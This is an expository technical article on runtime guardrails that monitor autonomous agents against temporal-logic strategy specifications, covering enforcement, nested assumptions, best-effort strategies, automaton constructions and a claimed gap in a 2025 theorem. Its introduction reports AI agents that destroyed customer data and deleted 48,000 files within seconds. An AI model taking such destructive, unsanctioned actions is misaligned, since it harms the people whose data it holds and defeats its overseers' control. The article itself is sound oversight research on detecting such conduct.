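# Runtime guardrails for agents under temporal-logic specifications: detecting the first history that no allowed strategy explains

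## Agents, histories and strategies: the background

In the formal study of autonomous agents, a runtime guardrail is a monitor that watches an agent as it acts and raises an alarm as soon as no allowed strategy could have produced the agent's actions so far. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves. A specification determines which strategies are allowed, and it is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time. The agent may follow any allowed strategy, and the monitor cannot see which one it chose, so the monitor checks whether at least one of them fits the record of the run.

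An organisation needs such a monitor when it deploys an agent that it cannot inspect. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a system a black box when no reliable model of it exists and an observer can see only its executions. A language model with access to a company's files is in practice such a system, and it can do serious damage before anyone reads the logs. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that the founder of PocketOS lost three months of customer data to an AI agent in nine seconds. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, an alarm is useful only if it comes within the first few actions.

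The following sections use the formulation of the problem from two 2026 papers. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, sets out the general theory and appeared at the conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning (KR). *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, by De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, covers organisations whose agents jointly carry out a process such as reimbursing travel expenses.

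Aminof and colleagues describe a manager who gives each agent a task and some information about what the other agents are doing. The manager knows that the agents are not fully under control, since an agent's biases may lead it to pursue a goal that is related to its task but different from it. The manager therefore specifies the strategies each agent may choose from, and later has to judge the agent only by its observable behaviour. The set-up does not depend on how the agent makes decisions. The agent may be a product of machine learning, and De Giacomo and colleagues point out that their framework also covers human staff.

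### Atoms, rounds and histories

The model uses a finite set of atomic facts, or atoms, each of which is true or false at any given time. Each atom belongs to one agent, and only that agent can set its value. In the travel-expense process of De Giacomo and colleagues, for instance, the traveller controls whether a claim counts as customer-facing or internal, the manager controls approval and denial of internal claims, and the environment controls whether the documentation is good. Aminof and colleagues treat the environment, where there is one, as another agent.

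Time passes in rounds. In each round, every agent makes a move by choosing values for its own atoms. A move that sets them all to false usually stands for doing nothing. Aminof and colleagues divide the agents into groups that take turns in a fixed order within the round, and the members of a group move in parallel. An agent's move can then depend on everything in earlier rounds and on the moves of earlier groups in the current round. In the business-process paper, all agents move at once.

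In the running example, an agent controls a single atom d, which is true in a round when the agent deletes a file. A backup service controls b, which is true when the service makes a backup. The agent moves first in every round and the service second. A round therefore has four possible outcomes: ∅ (neither event), {d}, {b} and {d, b}.

A trace is an infinite sequence of such rounds. To model a run that ends, one repeats its last state for ever. The expense process does this with an "end" event that persists once reached. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, defend infinite traces even for monitoring. They argue that only the observation is finite, because the system is still running when the observer stops to look.

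At any moment, the observer has a history, which is a finite beginning of a run. A history can end mid-round, for example after the agent has deleted a file but before the service has responded. A history that ends with a completed round is a full history, and the monitor works only on full histories. Both 2026 papers assume that the agents can base their moves on the complete past. Real logs are often less complete, and Bollig treats the harder case of an observer who sees only some of the atoms.

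### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing properties of traces. A formula is true or false at a given round of a trace. An atom is true at a round if it belongs to that round, and "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if … then" (→) work as in ordinary logic. Temporal operators let a formula's truth at one round depend on later rounds.

| Operator | True at round n when | Example |
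|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ is true at round n + 1 | X b: the service makes a backup in the next round |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some round m ≥ n, and φ is true at every round from n to m − 1 | ¬d U b: a backup comes at some point, and the agent deletes nothing in the rounds before it |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true at round n or at some later round | F b: sooner or later the service makes a backup |
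| G φ ("always") | φ is true at round n and at every later round | G ¬d: the agent never deletes anything |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first round. Only X and U are necessary, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. This "until" is strong, meaning that φ U ψ is false if ψ never becomes true, however long φ holds. A weak variant drops that requirement, and De Giacomo and colleagues need it to express that documentation keeps its quality until the next submission, which may never come.

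The operators can be combined. G F b holds on traces with infinitely many backups, because every round is followed by a later backup. In the expense process, the rule that a submission leads directly to a decision on the travel type has the form G(submission → X decision), and the traveller's goal is F approval. Eighteen formulas of this kind, joined by "and", describe the whole process.

### What a finite history can settle

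The monitor must reach its verdict from a finite history, but a formula describes an infinite trace. A finite history can be enough to show a violation, as with G ¬d, which the first delete violates whatever happens later. But even a million rounds without a backup don't violate F b, because the service may make one in the next round.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) turned this contrast into two definitions that are still standard. In them, a property is a set of traces.

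- A property P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace of P. Such a beginning is a bad prefix.
- A property P is a liveness property if every finite history, without exception, has some continuation that lies in P.

Informally, a safety property rules out some bad event. The definition requires that any such event occur at an identifiable point and that nothing later can remedy it. Examples include mutual exclusion (two processes are never in a critical section at the same time) and first-come-first-served. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as a program terminating or every request being answered, and it has no bad prefixes.

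Many properties combine safety and liveness. For example, a delete before the first backup permanently violates ¬d U b, while a run with neither deletes nor backups violates it only in the limit. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given P, let S be the set of all traces that have no bad prefix for P, and let L contain all traces that are in P or outside S. The intersection of S and L is then exactly P. S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because every history h has a continuation in L. If some continuation of h lies outside S, it is in L by definition. If every continuation lies in S, then h is not a bad prefix, so it has a continuation in P and therefore in L.

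A monitor that sees only finite histories can therefore detect breaches of S and nothing else. Amjad and colleagues re-proved the theorem by another route and checked their proofs by machine. They use three answers to whether a finite history satisfies a formula: definitely yes, definitely no, and not yet settled. A single delete gives "definitely no" for G ¬d, and a single backup gives "definitely yes" for F b. The answer for G F b is never settled, because any finite history can continue with infinitely many backups or with none.

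### Strategies

An LTL formula classifies traces, but it does not specify which agent brought a trace about or what that agent would have done had the others behaved differently. Expressing this requires strategies. A strategy for an agent is a function that assigns a move to every history at which it is the agent's turn. The deleting agent moves at full histories, including the empty one before round 1. The backup service moves at histories that end with the deleting agent's move in the current round, so its choice of b can depend on whether that agent has just deleted something.

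A strategy assigns a move to every history, including those that never occur. A history may never occur because the other agents happen not to make the moves that lead to it, or because the strategy itself excludes it. For example, the strategy "never delete" must still assign a move to histories in which the agent has already deleted a file. Under another strategy, the agent deletes in a round if and only if some earlier round contains a delete. These strategies are different functions, but no run distinguishes them, because an agent that follows either one never makes the first delete.

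A run reveals little of an agent's strategy. There is one possible full history before round 1, four before round 2, and sixteen before round 3. The deleting agent's strategy for three rounds has one yes-or-no entry for each of these 21 histories, which allows 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, different strategies. A three-round run reveals only three entries. The other 18 remain unknown, so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 strategies fit the observed history.

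### Consistent and enforce

A history or trace fits, or is consistent with, a strategy if every move the agent makes in it is the one the strategy prescribes for the history up to that point. The others may have made any moves. For example, in the history {b}, {d}, the service made a backup in round 1 and the agent deleted a file in round 2. This history is consistent with the strategy "delete exactly when the previous round contains a backup" and with "delete in every even-numbered round", but not with "never delete", because the agent deleted a file in round 2.

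Every history is consistent with at least one strategy. A history keeps growing, so the agent never faces the same history twice in a run and cannot respond to it in two different ways. This is true even if the agent chooses its actions by tossing coins. The monitor therefore cannot detect a violation until someone restricts which strategies the agent may use.

The narrowing uses the second notion, enforcement. A strategy enforces a property if, for every choice of strategies by the other agents, the resulting trace has the property. Equivalently, every trace consistent with the strategy has the property. In a weaker version, the other agents choose only from sets of strategies that the agent presumes.

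Whether an agent can enforce a property depends on who controls which atoms and on the order of moves. For example, the backup service can enforce the requirement that d and b have the same truth value in each round, because it moves second and can copy the agent's move. The agent cannot enforce it, because the service can respond by doing the opposite. If the two moved in parallel, neither could enforce it.

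A strategy enforces a property only if every run it permits satisfies that property, including runs that the other agents never brought about. Suppose that the agent does nothing in any round and the service makes a backup in round 1. The trace satisfies F b, but the agent's strategy did not enforce F b, since the service might have stayed idle for ever. Consistency, by contrast, is a relation between a strategy and one run, and an observer can check it move by move.

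### The delete-and-backup example

The running example gives the deleting agent the formula

G(d → X b),

which requires the service to follow every delete with a backup in the next round. The timing is strict. A trace that begins {d}, {b}, {d, b}, {b} and continues with empty rounds satisfies the formula, because a backup comes directly after each of the two deletes. A trace that begins {d, b}, ∅ violates it: the backup in round 1 coincides with the delete, and round 2 has none. The formula expresses a safety property, whose bad event is a round without a backup immediately after a round with a delete. The agent, to whom the manager gives this formula as its specification, controls d and has no control over b.

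## From a specification to a set of allowed strategies

Since the agent does not control b, the manager needs a set of strategies to judge it by, and Aminof and colleagues describe such sets with strategy expressions. These take two forms:

- Enforce(φ) is the set of all strategies with which the agent enforces φ, whatever the other agents do.
- Enforce(φ, Θ) is the set of all strategies with which the agent enforces φ provided that every other agent keeps to the assumption Θ.

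The assumption Θ lists one set of strategies for each other agent, and each set is also written as a strategy expression. If the manager assumes nothing about an agent, the manager enters Enforce(true), which contains all of that agent's strategies. A subscript shows whose strategies an expression describes. In the running example, the deleting agent is agent 1 and the backup service is agent 2.

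Without an assumption, the agent's specification is

α₁ = Enforce₁(G(d → X b)).

If a strategy deletes a file in some run, the service can stay idle in the next round, which makes the formula false. The set α₁ therefore contains exactly the strategies that never delete a file in any run. The first delete is already a violation, even if the service makes its backup on time, because no strategy in the set could have produced it.

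Now let the manager add the assumption that the service enforces the same formula:

α₁ = Enforce₁(G(d → X b), (Enforce₂(G(d → X b)))).

The service can enforce the formula, for instance by making a backup in every round. If it does, every trace satisfies the formula no matter what the agent does, so every agent strategy is in the set, including the one that deletes a file in every round. With the same goal, the assumption about the service has replaced a total ban on deleting with no restriction. In general, the more strategies the manager lists for the other agents, the harder the goal is to enforce and the fewer strategies remain for the agent.

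### Assumptions within assumptions

Nested assumptions can produce something between these extremes. Suppose that the service needs a pause after each backup. The manager then expects a backup after every delete, but never backups in two consecutive rounds:

ψ = G(d → X b) ∧ G(b → X ¬b).

The service cannot enforce ψ by itself. If the agent deletes in rounds 1 and 2, the service must either miss a backup or make two in a row. It can enforce ψ if it may presume that the agent never deletes in consecutive rounds. The manager writes this into the agent's specification in steps:

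α₁ = Enforce₁(G(d → X b), (α₂))

α₂ = Enforce₂(ψ, (Enforce₁(G(d → X ¬d)))).

As long as the service keeps to α₂, the agent may now delete files, but never in two consecutive rounds. A second delete in a row would release the service from its obligation, which covers only agents that pause, and the service could then skip the backup that the first delete requires. This restriction follows from what the agent presumes about the service's presumptions, not from the agent's own goal.

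Here α₂ describes what agent 1 assumes about the service. The service's own specification is a separate expression and may differ from α₂. Aminof and colleagues allow an agent to be wrong about another agent's goal, and two agents to hold contradictory assumptions about a third.

This freedom comes from the third-person view, in which the manager writes every specification. The earlier *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) took a first-person view and computed a strategy for one protagonist, which attributes a goal to each of its peers. The peers share the protagonist's model of the world but assume nothing about one another. In the 2026 framework, the manager's specification also allows for the agent's known biases, so it need not match the task. A manager who asked for no deletions, but knows that the agent tends to tidy up after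 a backup, can specify a set of strategies that includes this tidying.

### Turning assumptions into traces

A monitor sees moves, so an assumption about the strategies of others is awkward to work with. A short lemma replaces it with a set of traces. Let Cns(Θ) be the set of traces in which every other agent's moves are consistent with some strategy that Θ lists for that agent. Let Cns(Θ) ⇒ φ be the set of traces that either lie outside Cns(Θ) or satisfy φ. The lemma then states:

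A strategy enforces φ under Θ exactly when it enforces Cns(Θ) ⇒ φ.

For the proof, first suppose that a strategy σ enforces φ under Θ, and take any trace consistent with σ. If the trace lies outside Cns(Θ), there is nothing to show. If it lies inside, some choice of strategies from Θ fits the other agents' moves. Together with σ, these strategies produce exactly one trace, which must be the one we took, so it satisfies φ.

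For the converse, suppose that σ enforces Cns(Θ) ⇒ φ. Choose any strategies from Θ for the other agents and consider the trace that they produce together with σ. This trace belongs to Cns(Θ) by definition, so it satisfies φ. ∎

The set Cns(Θ) combines the traces of all the listed strategies without recording which strategy produced each trace. The 2025 paper calls it somewhat surprising that the proof never needs this information. In practice, this means ordinary automata, which read one trace at a time, can handle assumptions of any depth.

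In the running example, every trace that satisfies G(d → X b) is consistent with some service strategy that enforces it. Cns(Θ) is therefore the set of all traces that satisfy the formula. The condition on the agent becomes "if G(d → X b), then G(d → X b)", which is true on every trace. By the lemma, every agent strategy is therefore allowed.

### Why the plain implication is too strict

Without Cns, the plain formula "assumption implies goal" in general allows fewer strategies, though for G(d → X b) the result is the same.

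An example adapted from Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, shows the difference. Let the assumption be that the service enforces

b ∨ X F d,

so that either the service makes a backup in round 1 or the agent deletes something after round 1. The service must decide about its backup in round 1, when it cannot know what the agent will do later. The only way to enforce the formula is to make the backup. Cns(Θ) therefore contains exactly the traces with a backup in round 1.

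Let the agent's goal be b, a backup in round 1. Under the assumption, every agent strategy enforces this goal, but only strategies that never delete after a missed first backup enforce the plain implication (b ∨ X F d) → b. If the service makes no backup in round 1 and the agent deletes a file in round 2, the delete makes the left side true while the right side is false, so the implication fails. A monitor built on this formula would raise an alarm against the agent in round 2, although the service had already departed from the assumption in round 1.

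The error is always in this direction. If the other agents use strategies that enforce the assumed formula, the resulting trace satisfies it, so a strategy that enforces the plain implication also achieves the goal against them. The converse fails because some traces satisfy the assumed formula by luck or through the agent's own moves, even though no enforcing strategy of the others could have produced them.

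For decades the difference mattered little, because engineers mostly wanted to compute a single working strategy. *Planning under LTL Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for one agent and an environment that take turns, some strategy enforces the plain implication exactly when some strategy enforces the goal under the assumption. The proof requires that the environment can enforce the assumption. If no agent strategy enforces the implication, then by a classical theorem on infinite games the environment has a strategy that makes the assumption true and the goal false against every agent strategy. Because this environment strategy enforces the assumption, the agent would have to achieve the goal against it, so no agent strategy enforces the goal under the assumption either. The plain implication is therefore safe to use when only one strategy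 is needed, but a guardrail depends on the whole set of allowed strategies, and using the implication to define that set produces false alarms.

The 2024 paper also gives a test for when the plain formula is exact. A history is pending if the assumed formula can still come true, but only with the agent's help. The set of traces that satisfy the formula equals Cns(Θ) if and only if no history is pending. G(d → X b) passes the test because, after any history, either a required backup is already missing or the service can guarantee the formula by making a backup in every later round. The formula b ∨ X F d fails because, after a first round without a backup, it can come true only if the agent later makes a delete.

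### Empty sets

Two kinds of specification lead to extreme results, and a manager can write either by accident.

If the agent cannot enforce its goal, the set of allowed strategies is empty. This happens with Enforce₁(F b), because the service may never make a backup. With no allowed strategies, even the empty history is a violation, so the monitor raises its alarm before the agent has moved. Such an alarm is evidence of a fault in the specification, not of misconduct by the agent.

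If some other agent has no strategy that meets the assumption, there is no combination of strategies against which the agent has to succeed, so every agent strategy enforces every goal, even the formula "false". This can easily happen in the example of the service with the pause. If the manager writes Enforce₂(ψ) and forgets the inner assumption that the agent pauses too, the service's set of allowed strategies is empty, and the specification allows the agent every strategy even though it looks strict.

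A related defect of the plain implication, "assumption implies goal", is that the agent can satisfy it by violating the assumption. In an example from the 2024 paper, an agent's goal is to drive a car to another city, assuming the car does not crash. The agent can satisfy the implication by driving into a wall. Reading the assumption as a set of strategies doesn't help, because the environment cannot prevent the agent from crashing, so the set is empty and the agent may again do anything.

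For this reason, *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) accepts only non-empty sets as assumptions. The 2026 definitions permit empty ones, with the consequence noted. A manager who uses them should therefore check the agent's own set and every expression inside an assumption for emptiness before deployment. In a nested specification, the effect alternates from level to level. An empty set at one level removes all restrictions on the agent at the next level up, and that unrestricted agent may make someone else's goal unenforceable.

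### Best effort when nothing is certain

Many reasonable goals are unenforceable because they need some cooperation. Suppose that the agent has to free disk space, so its goal is to delete at least once and to have a backup follow every delete:

F d ∧ G(d → X b).

Without an assumption about the service, no strategy enforces this goal, so the set of enforcing strategies is empty and cannot help a monitor. Some strategies are still worse than others. An agent that never deletes always fails, while one that deletes once succeeds if the service responds.

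*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) makes this precise using dominance, a comparison from game theory. One strategy dominates another if it achieves the goal in every case where the other does. Each case is a choice of strategies by the other agents that the assumption permits. The dominance is strict if the first strategy also succeeds in at least one case where the second fails. A strategy is best-effort if no strategy strictly dominates it.

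In the disk-space example, "delete in round 1 and never again" is a best-effort strategy, but "never delete" is not. A strategy that deletes again after the first backup is not best-effort either, because the agent could have secured the goal by stopping there, and the second delete puts the goal at risk again. A guardrail for best-effort strategies can therefore raise an alarm at the history {d}, {b}, {d}, even though the goal was unenforceable at the start.

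Best-effort strategies exist for every LTL goal, so the empty history is never a violation. If the goal is enforceable, the best-effort strategies are exactly the enforcing ones, because an enforcing strategy always succeeds and so strictly dominates any strategy that does not. Computing a best-effort strategy has the same worst-case complexity as computing an enforcing one. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) extends the idea to several objectives on finite traces. The agent enforces the objectives it can, and if the environment's cooperation makes another objective enforceable during the run, the agent enforces that one too.

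With best effort, the plain implication can allow strategies that are certain to fail when the environment follows its rules, which is worse than excluding some acceptable strategies. *Best-Effort Synthesis* illustrates this with the Star Wars droid C-3PO, who has to load cargo at a space port and wants to survive until rescue. Under the port's rules, a droid that stops loading while boxes are waiting will be dismantled, so a best-effort strategy under these rules keeps loading. For the plain formula "rules imply survival", however, loading nothing in the first step can also count as best effort, even though it guarantees destruction under the actual rules. This is because a port could break its rules by sparing the idle droid, but follow them by dismantling a droid that loads and fails to finish in time. Against that port, only the idle droid makes the implication true.

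### Three settings in the travel-expense process

De Giacomo and colleagues use best effort throughout their business-process framework. In the travel-expense example, the executive manager decides only internal claims. A customer-facing claim goes to an expense handler, who approves it, denies it or asks for a new submission. The traveller wants approval, and the handler wants well-documented claims approved and poorly documented ones denied or resubmitted. The executive manager wants only that a decision is made. The allowed strategies depend on who chooses them and on what the agents assume about one another.

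Under *central control*, one controller chooses the strategies of all three agents together, from the combinations that enforce all goals at once. If no combination does, it uses best-effort ones. De Giacomo and colleagues describe one combination that works: the traveller files well-documented claims as customer-facing and the rest as internal, the handler approves the well-documented ones, and the executive manager approves everything that arrives.

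Each agent can choose its own strategy under an explicit assumption that the organisation writes down. For example, the traveller might assume that the handler approves good documentation and returns bad documentation, and that the executive manager denies every internal claim. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that the traveller can then guarantee approval only by always filing claims as customer-facing. This guarantee also requires the assumption that the documentation is eventually good, because a claim whose documentation is bad at every submission circulates for ever. Without that assumption, the traveller's enforcing set is empty and only best-effort strategies remain.

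With *implicit assumptions*, nobody writes the assumptions down. Each agent makes its best effort and presumes that the others do the same. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, the traveller then sends poorly documented claims down the internal route, because a best-effort handler would rather deny them than ask for resubmission. But denial and resubmission both satisfy the handler's goal as they formalize it, so a best-effort handler may do either. Filing a poorly documented claim as customer-facing therefore remains a best effort for the traveller, since the handler may return it and the next version may be better.

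### Specifications that refer to each other

With implicit assumptions, each agent's set depends on the sets of the others, which depend on it in turn. For enforcing strategies and two agents, the equations are

Σ₁ = Enforce₁(φ₁, (Σ₂)) and Σ₂ = Enforce₂(φ₂, (Σ₁)).

The KR paper's strategy expressions exclude such circles because each must end in an expression without an assumption. Circles are difficult to handle because enlarging one agent's set tends to shrink the other's, so the usual theorems that guarantee a solution do not apply directly to the system.

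Suppose the agent and the service move at the same time, and both have the goal that a delete and a backup in round 1 occur together or not at all. The equations have four solutions. In one, both act, and in another, neither does. In the other two, one side's set is empty and the other's contains every strategy, because any strategy is acceptable when the other side is assumed to have none. A computation that starts with all strategies in both sets finds none of these solutions. Neither side can enforce the goal against an unrestricted partner, so both sets become empty. Both then become full again, and the computation alternates forever.

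Two agents always have at least one solution, because enlarging Σ₂ shrinks Σ₁, which in turn enlarges Σ₂, so the two reversals cancel out. Three agents may have none. Suppose three backup services form a ring, and each one's specification requires that it or its right-hand neighbour make a backup in round 1. A service may skip its backup exactly when its right-hand neighbour may not. "May skip" and "may not skip" would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three services.

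Aminof and colleagues doubt that solutions would be useful even where they exist. An agent that could have enforced its goal alone may end up with a strategy that fails as soon as the other agent deviates. If there are several solutions, the agents need a way to agree on one, and agents that can agree might as well make a joint plan. De Giacomo and colleagues leave open how to choose fairly between solutions that give more freedom to one agent or to another.

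For best-effort strategies, De Giacomo and colleagues claim that the corresponding equations have a single maximal solution, which gives each agent as much freedom as possible. They support this with a proof sketch that starts with all strategies, removes those that others strictly dominate, and repeats the removal against the smaller sets until nothing changes.

However, the equations can lack a solution if they are read literally. Let the agent and the service again move simultaneously in round 1. The agent wants at least one of d and b to be true, and the service wants both to have the same value. Against an unrestricted service, deleting dominates not deleting, so elimination leaves the agent only the delete. The service's best reply is then to make a backup, and elimination stops. But not deleting also achieves the agent's goal against a service that is certain to make a backup, so under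 the equation that option must return to the agent's set. Skipping the backup is then a best effort for the service again, so the agent's only best effort is to delete, and the cycle repeats. The elimination procedure avoids this cycle only because it never readmits a strategy it has removed. A guardrail for this setting can use the sets that the procedure leaves, provided that the manager defines what is allowed by the procedure rather than the equations.

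## Building the automaton of explainable traces

A set α of allowed strategies is usually infinite, so a monitor cannot check them one at a time. It needs only the set Cns(α) of traces consistent with at least one strategy in α, which a finite automaton can represent exactly. Aminof and colleagues build such an automaton for any specification made from the two Enforce forms, though not for best-effort sets. They translate the formula into an automaton, treat it as a game board, find the positions from which the agent can still enforce the formula, and remove the rest. If the specification contains assumptions, they repeat the procedure for each one, starting with the innermost.

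### From the formula to an automaton

A deterministic automaton has finitely many states and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each current state and each possible round. As it reads a trace, it passes through a single infinite sequence of states, its run. The current state has to carry everything about the past that still matters for the formula. For G(d → X b) this is very little, and three states are enough:

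- "clear": no backup is due in the coming round.
- "owed": the last round contained a delete, so the coming round must contain a backup.
- "broken": a required backup did not come.

The automaton starts in "clear" and moves as follows.

| Current state | ∅ | {b} | {d} | {d, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | clear | owed | owed |
| owed | broken | clear | broken | owed |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

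In "owed", the round {d, b} leads back to "owed", because the backup answers the earlier delete and the new delete requires another backup.

An automaton that reads finite words accepts a word if the run ends in a final state. A trace is infinite, so the automaton needs a different criterion. Aminof and colleagues use Emerson-Lei acceptance, which attaches labels to states and accepts a run if a Boolean formula holds for the labels it visits infinitely often. In the example, "broken" carries a label x, and the acceptance formula is ¬x. A run that enters "broken" stays there and visits x infinitely often, so the automaton rejects the trace. The same scheme covers properties without a point of failure. For "if there are infinitely many deletes, there are infinitely many backups", one label marks the states that follow a delete, another marks those that follow a backup, and the acceptance formula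 is "if the first, then the second".

Automata with this kind of acceptance are easy to combine. Negating the acceptance formula gives the complement of a set of traces. Running two automata side by side and joining their acceptance formulas with "and" gives the intersection of their sets, and joining them with "or" gives the union. This is useful because an assumption turns the agent's goal into the combination Cns(Θ) ⇒ φ.

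A second advantage is that acceptance depends only on what happens infinitely often in a run, so the beginning has no effect. Whether the agent can still enforce the property after a given history therefore depends only on the state that history leads to. This leaves finitely many states to check, even though there are infinitely many histories.

### The game between the agent and everyone else

A game on the automaton shows where the agent can enforce the formula. A token starts on the initial state. In each round, the agent chooses values for its atoms, the others choose values for theirs, and the token moves to the state given in the table. The agent wins if the automaton accepts the run.

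All the other agents count as one opponent. This does not make the game harder for the agent, because an enforcing strategy must already succeed against anything the others could do together.

For a safety property, a simple elimination finds the states from which the agent can win:

1. Start with the states in which the formula is still intact, "clear" and "owed".
2. In "owed", the service can stay idle, which moves the token to "broken" whether or not the agent deletes. Remove "owed".
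3. In "clear", the agent can refrain from deleting, and the token then stays in "clear" whatever the service does. No further state drops out.

The agent can therefore enforce G(d → X b) only from "clear". From "owed", the formula can still hold, but only if the service makes its backup. Other acceptance conditions need a more elaborate algorithm, but the result is again a set of winning states. Aminof and colleagues computed this set in 2025 by solving a separate game from each state.

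The last step makes the automaton reject every run that enters a losing state. In the example, only the state "clear" remains, and the rounds ∅ and {b} lead back to it. The automaton now accepts exactly the traces without a delete, in agreement with the previous section.

### A lucky gamble

In this example, checking the state in which a round ends is enough. Whatever the service does, a delete in "clear" leads to "owed", which is a losing state. With a small change to the formula, this test can fail.

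Let the specification be Enforce₁(G(d → b)), so that every delete needs a backup in the same round. The agent still moves first and the service second. The automaton needs only the states "clear" and "broken", and only the round {d} leads from "clear" to "broken". From "clear", the agent can enforce the formula only by never deleting, since the service can leave any delete without a backup.

Now suppose the agent deletes a file in round 1, the service happens to make a backup, and nothing happens in any later round. The automaton never leaves "clear", a state from which the agent can enforce the formula. Yet no enforcing strategy could have started with a delete, because the service might not have made a backup.

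The construction in the 2025 paper tests only the state reached. It redirects all transitions out of losing states to a rejecting state and leaves the others unchanged. According to Theorem 8, the resulting automaton accepts exactly the traces consistent with some enforcing strategy. The lucky gamble is a counterexample, which the reader can check from the definitions. In the paper, the agent moves first and the environment responds, so the environment corresponds to the service.

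1. The trace {d, b}, ∅, ∅, … satisfies G(d → b), so the original automaton accepts it.
2. The run visits only "clear", which is a winning state. The construction redirects none of the transitions it uses, so the new automaton accepts the trace as well.
3. Any strategy that deletes in round 1 fails if the service stays idle in that round. No enforcing strategy is therefore consistent with the trace.

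The proof of Theorem 8 has a gap where it passes from histories to states. It relies on an earlier theorem in the same paper, which states that a trace is consistent with an enforcing strategy if and only if the trace satisfies the property and the agent can enforce the property from every history along the trace. In the lucky gamble, one of these histories ends mid-round, after the delete and before the service's reply. The agent can no longer enforce the property from there, so the earlier theorem correctly excludes this trace. But the proof of Theorem 8 assigns states only to full histories, so it misses the one that ends mid-round.

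Checking mid-round histories would not fully solve the problem either. If the agent and the service moved in parallel, no history would contain the delete without the backup, so the check would again miss the gamble. For a component that moves alone at the end of a round, such as the backup service, testing the state is enough, because nothing else can influence where the round ends.

A guardrail built with the state test would raise an alarm at {d} but not at {d, b}, although the agent made the same move in both. Inside an assumption, the error has the opposite effect. It makes Cns(Θ) too large, so the agent has to achieve its goal on traces that the others' permitted strategies cannot produce. This removes strategies from the agent's set and can cause false alarms.

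### Testing the move instead of the state

The repair is to test the agent's move. A move is safe if, however the others complete the round, the agent can still enforce its property afterwards. The corrected automaton has one additional state, which rejects everything, and differs from the original in two ways:

- If the agent cannot enforce the property from the initial state, the automaton rejects every trace.
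- Every round in which the agent's move is unsafe leads to the rejecting state.

All other transitions and the acceptance condition stay the same. One extra state is enough because the current state and the round together determine whether the move was safe. For G(d → b), the three versions differ in the state "clear" as follows.

| Version of the automaton | ∅ | {b} | {d} | {d, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
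| Original | clear | clear | broken | clear |
| Testing the state reached | clear | clear | rejection | clear |
| Testing the move | clear | clear | rejection | rejection |

The corrected automaton accepts exactly the traces consistent with some enforcing strategy. We first show that it accepts all such traces. If a trace is consistent with an enforcing strategy σ, it satisfies the property, so the original automaton accepts it. Each of the agent's moves in the trace is safe, because σ still guarantees the property however the others complete the round. The corrected automaton therefore never enters the rejecting state, so it accepts the trace too.

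For the converse, take a trace τ that the corrected automaton accepts. We need an enforcing strategy that could have produced it. Let the agent make the moves in τ for as long as the others make theirs. Once they depart from τ, the agent switches to a strategy that enforces the property from the current position. Such a strategy always exists:

- If the others depart from τ before the agent's turn in a round, the round began in a winning state, from which the agent can enforce the property whatever they do first.
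- If they depart at the same time as the agent's move or after it, that move was safe, so the round ends in a winning state.

If the others never depart from τ, the outcome is τ itself, which has the property. If they do, the agent wins from the point of the switch, and the earlier rounds do not affect acceptance. The strategy therefore enforces the property, and τ is consistent with it. ∎

The automaton must keep its acceptance condition because safe moves alone do not guarantee that the agent satisfies its specification. Under Enforce₁(F d), for example, the agent can safely postpone the delete in every round, but no enforcing strategy produces a trace with no delete.

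### A game that already contains the test

In 2026, Aminof and colleagues stated the corresponding theorem for agents that move in any fixed order and referred to the 2025 paper for the proof. The 2026 paper also contains a game that provides the missing test, although they introduce it to compute strategies.

In each round of the game, the agent sees some of the others' moves before its own turn but not the rest. Aminof and colleagues turn this into a game between two alternating players by having the opponent complete the previous round and then open the next in a single turn. The agent then replies, having seen exactly what it would have seen in the original order. A position in the game pairs the automaton's state at the start of the round with the moves made so far in that round, including the agent's own pending move.

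G(d → b) has four such pairs and a separate starting position. The agent wins from the pair of "clear" and "no delete", but loses from the pair of "clear" and "delete" because the opponent completes the round without a backup. A move is safe exactly when the agent wins from the pair it creates, so solving the game from every pair yields all the safe moves. The number of pairs exceeds the number of states by a factor that depends only on the number of atoms. Aminof and colleagues treat the number of atoms as fixed, so their bounds on size and running time still hold after the repair.

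### From the innermost assumption outwards

When there are assumptions Θ, the construction first builds an automaton for Cns(Θ), then forms the agent's property, Cns(Θ) ⇒ φ. If Θ lists strategies for several other agents, Cns(Θ) is the intersection of their sets. Each of those sets may depend on further assumptions, so the computation starts with an expression that has no assumptions. At every level it combines automata, solves a game for the agent at that level, and removes that agent's unsafe moves.

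The backup service that needs a pause shows how this works. The agent has to enforce G(d → X b) under the assumption that the service follows

α₂ = Enforce₂(ψ, (Enforce₁(G(d → X ¬d)))),

where ψ requires a backup after every delete and forbids backups in consecutive rounds.

The agent controls its deletes and can always pause, so every trace that satisfies G(d → X ¬d) is consistent with a strategy that enforces this formula. At the innermost level, the set therefore contains exactly the traces without consecutive deletes.

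At the middle level, the service has to enforce "if there are no consecutive deletes, then ψ". Until the agent deletes twice in a row, the service must make every backup that is due and never make two in succession. The game also rules out making a backup in the same round as a delete, because the delete requires a backup in the next round and the backup just made forbids one. Only a second consecutive delete would release the service from this conflict, and the service cannot make the agent issue one. From the round of the first such second delete onward, the service may do anything.

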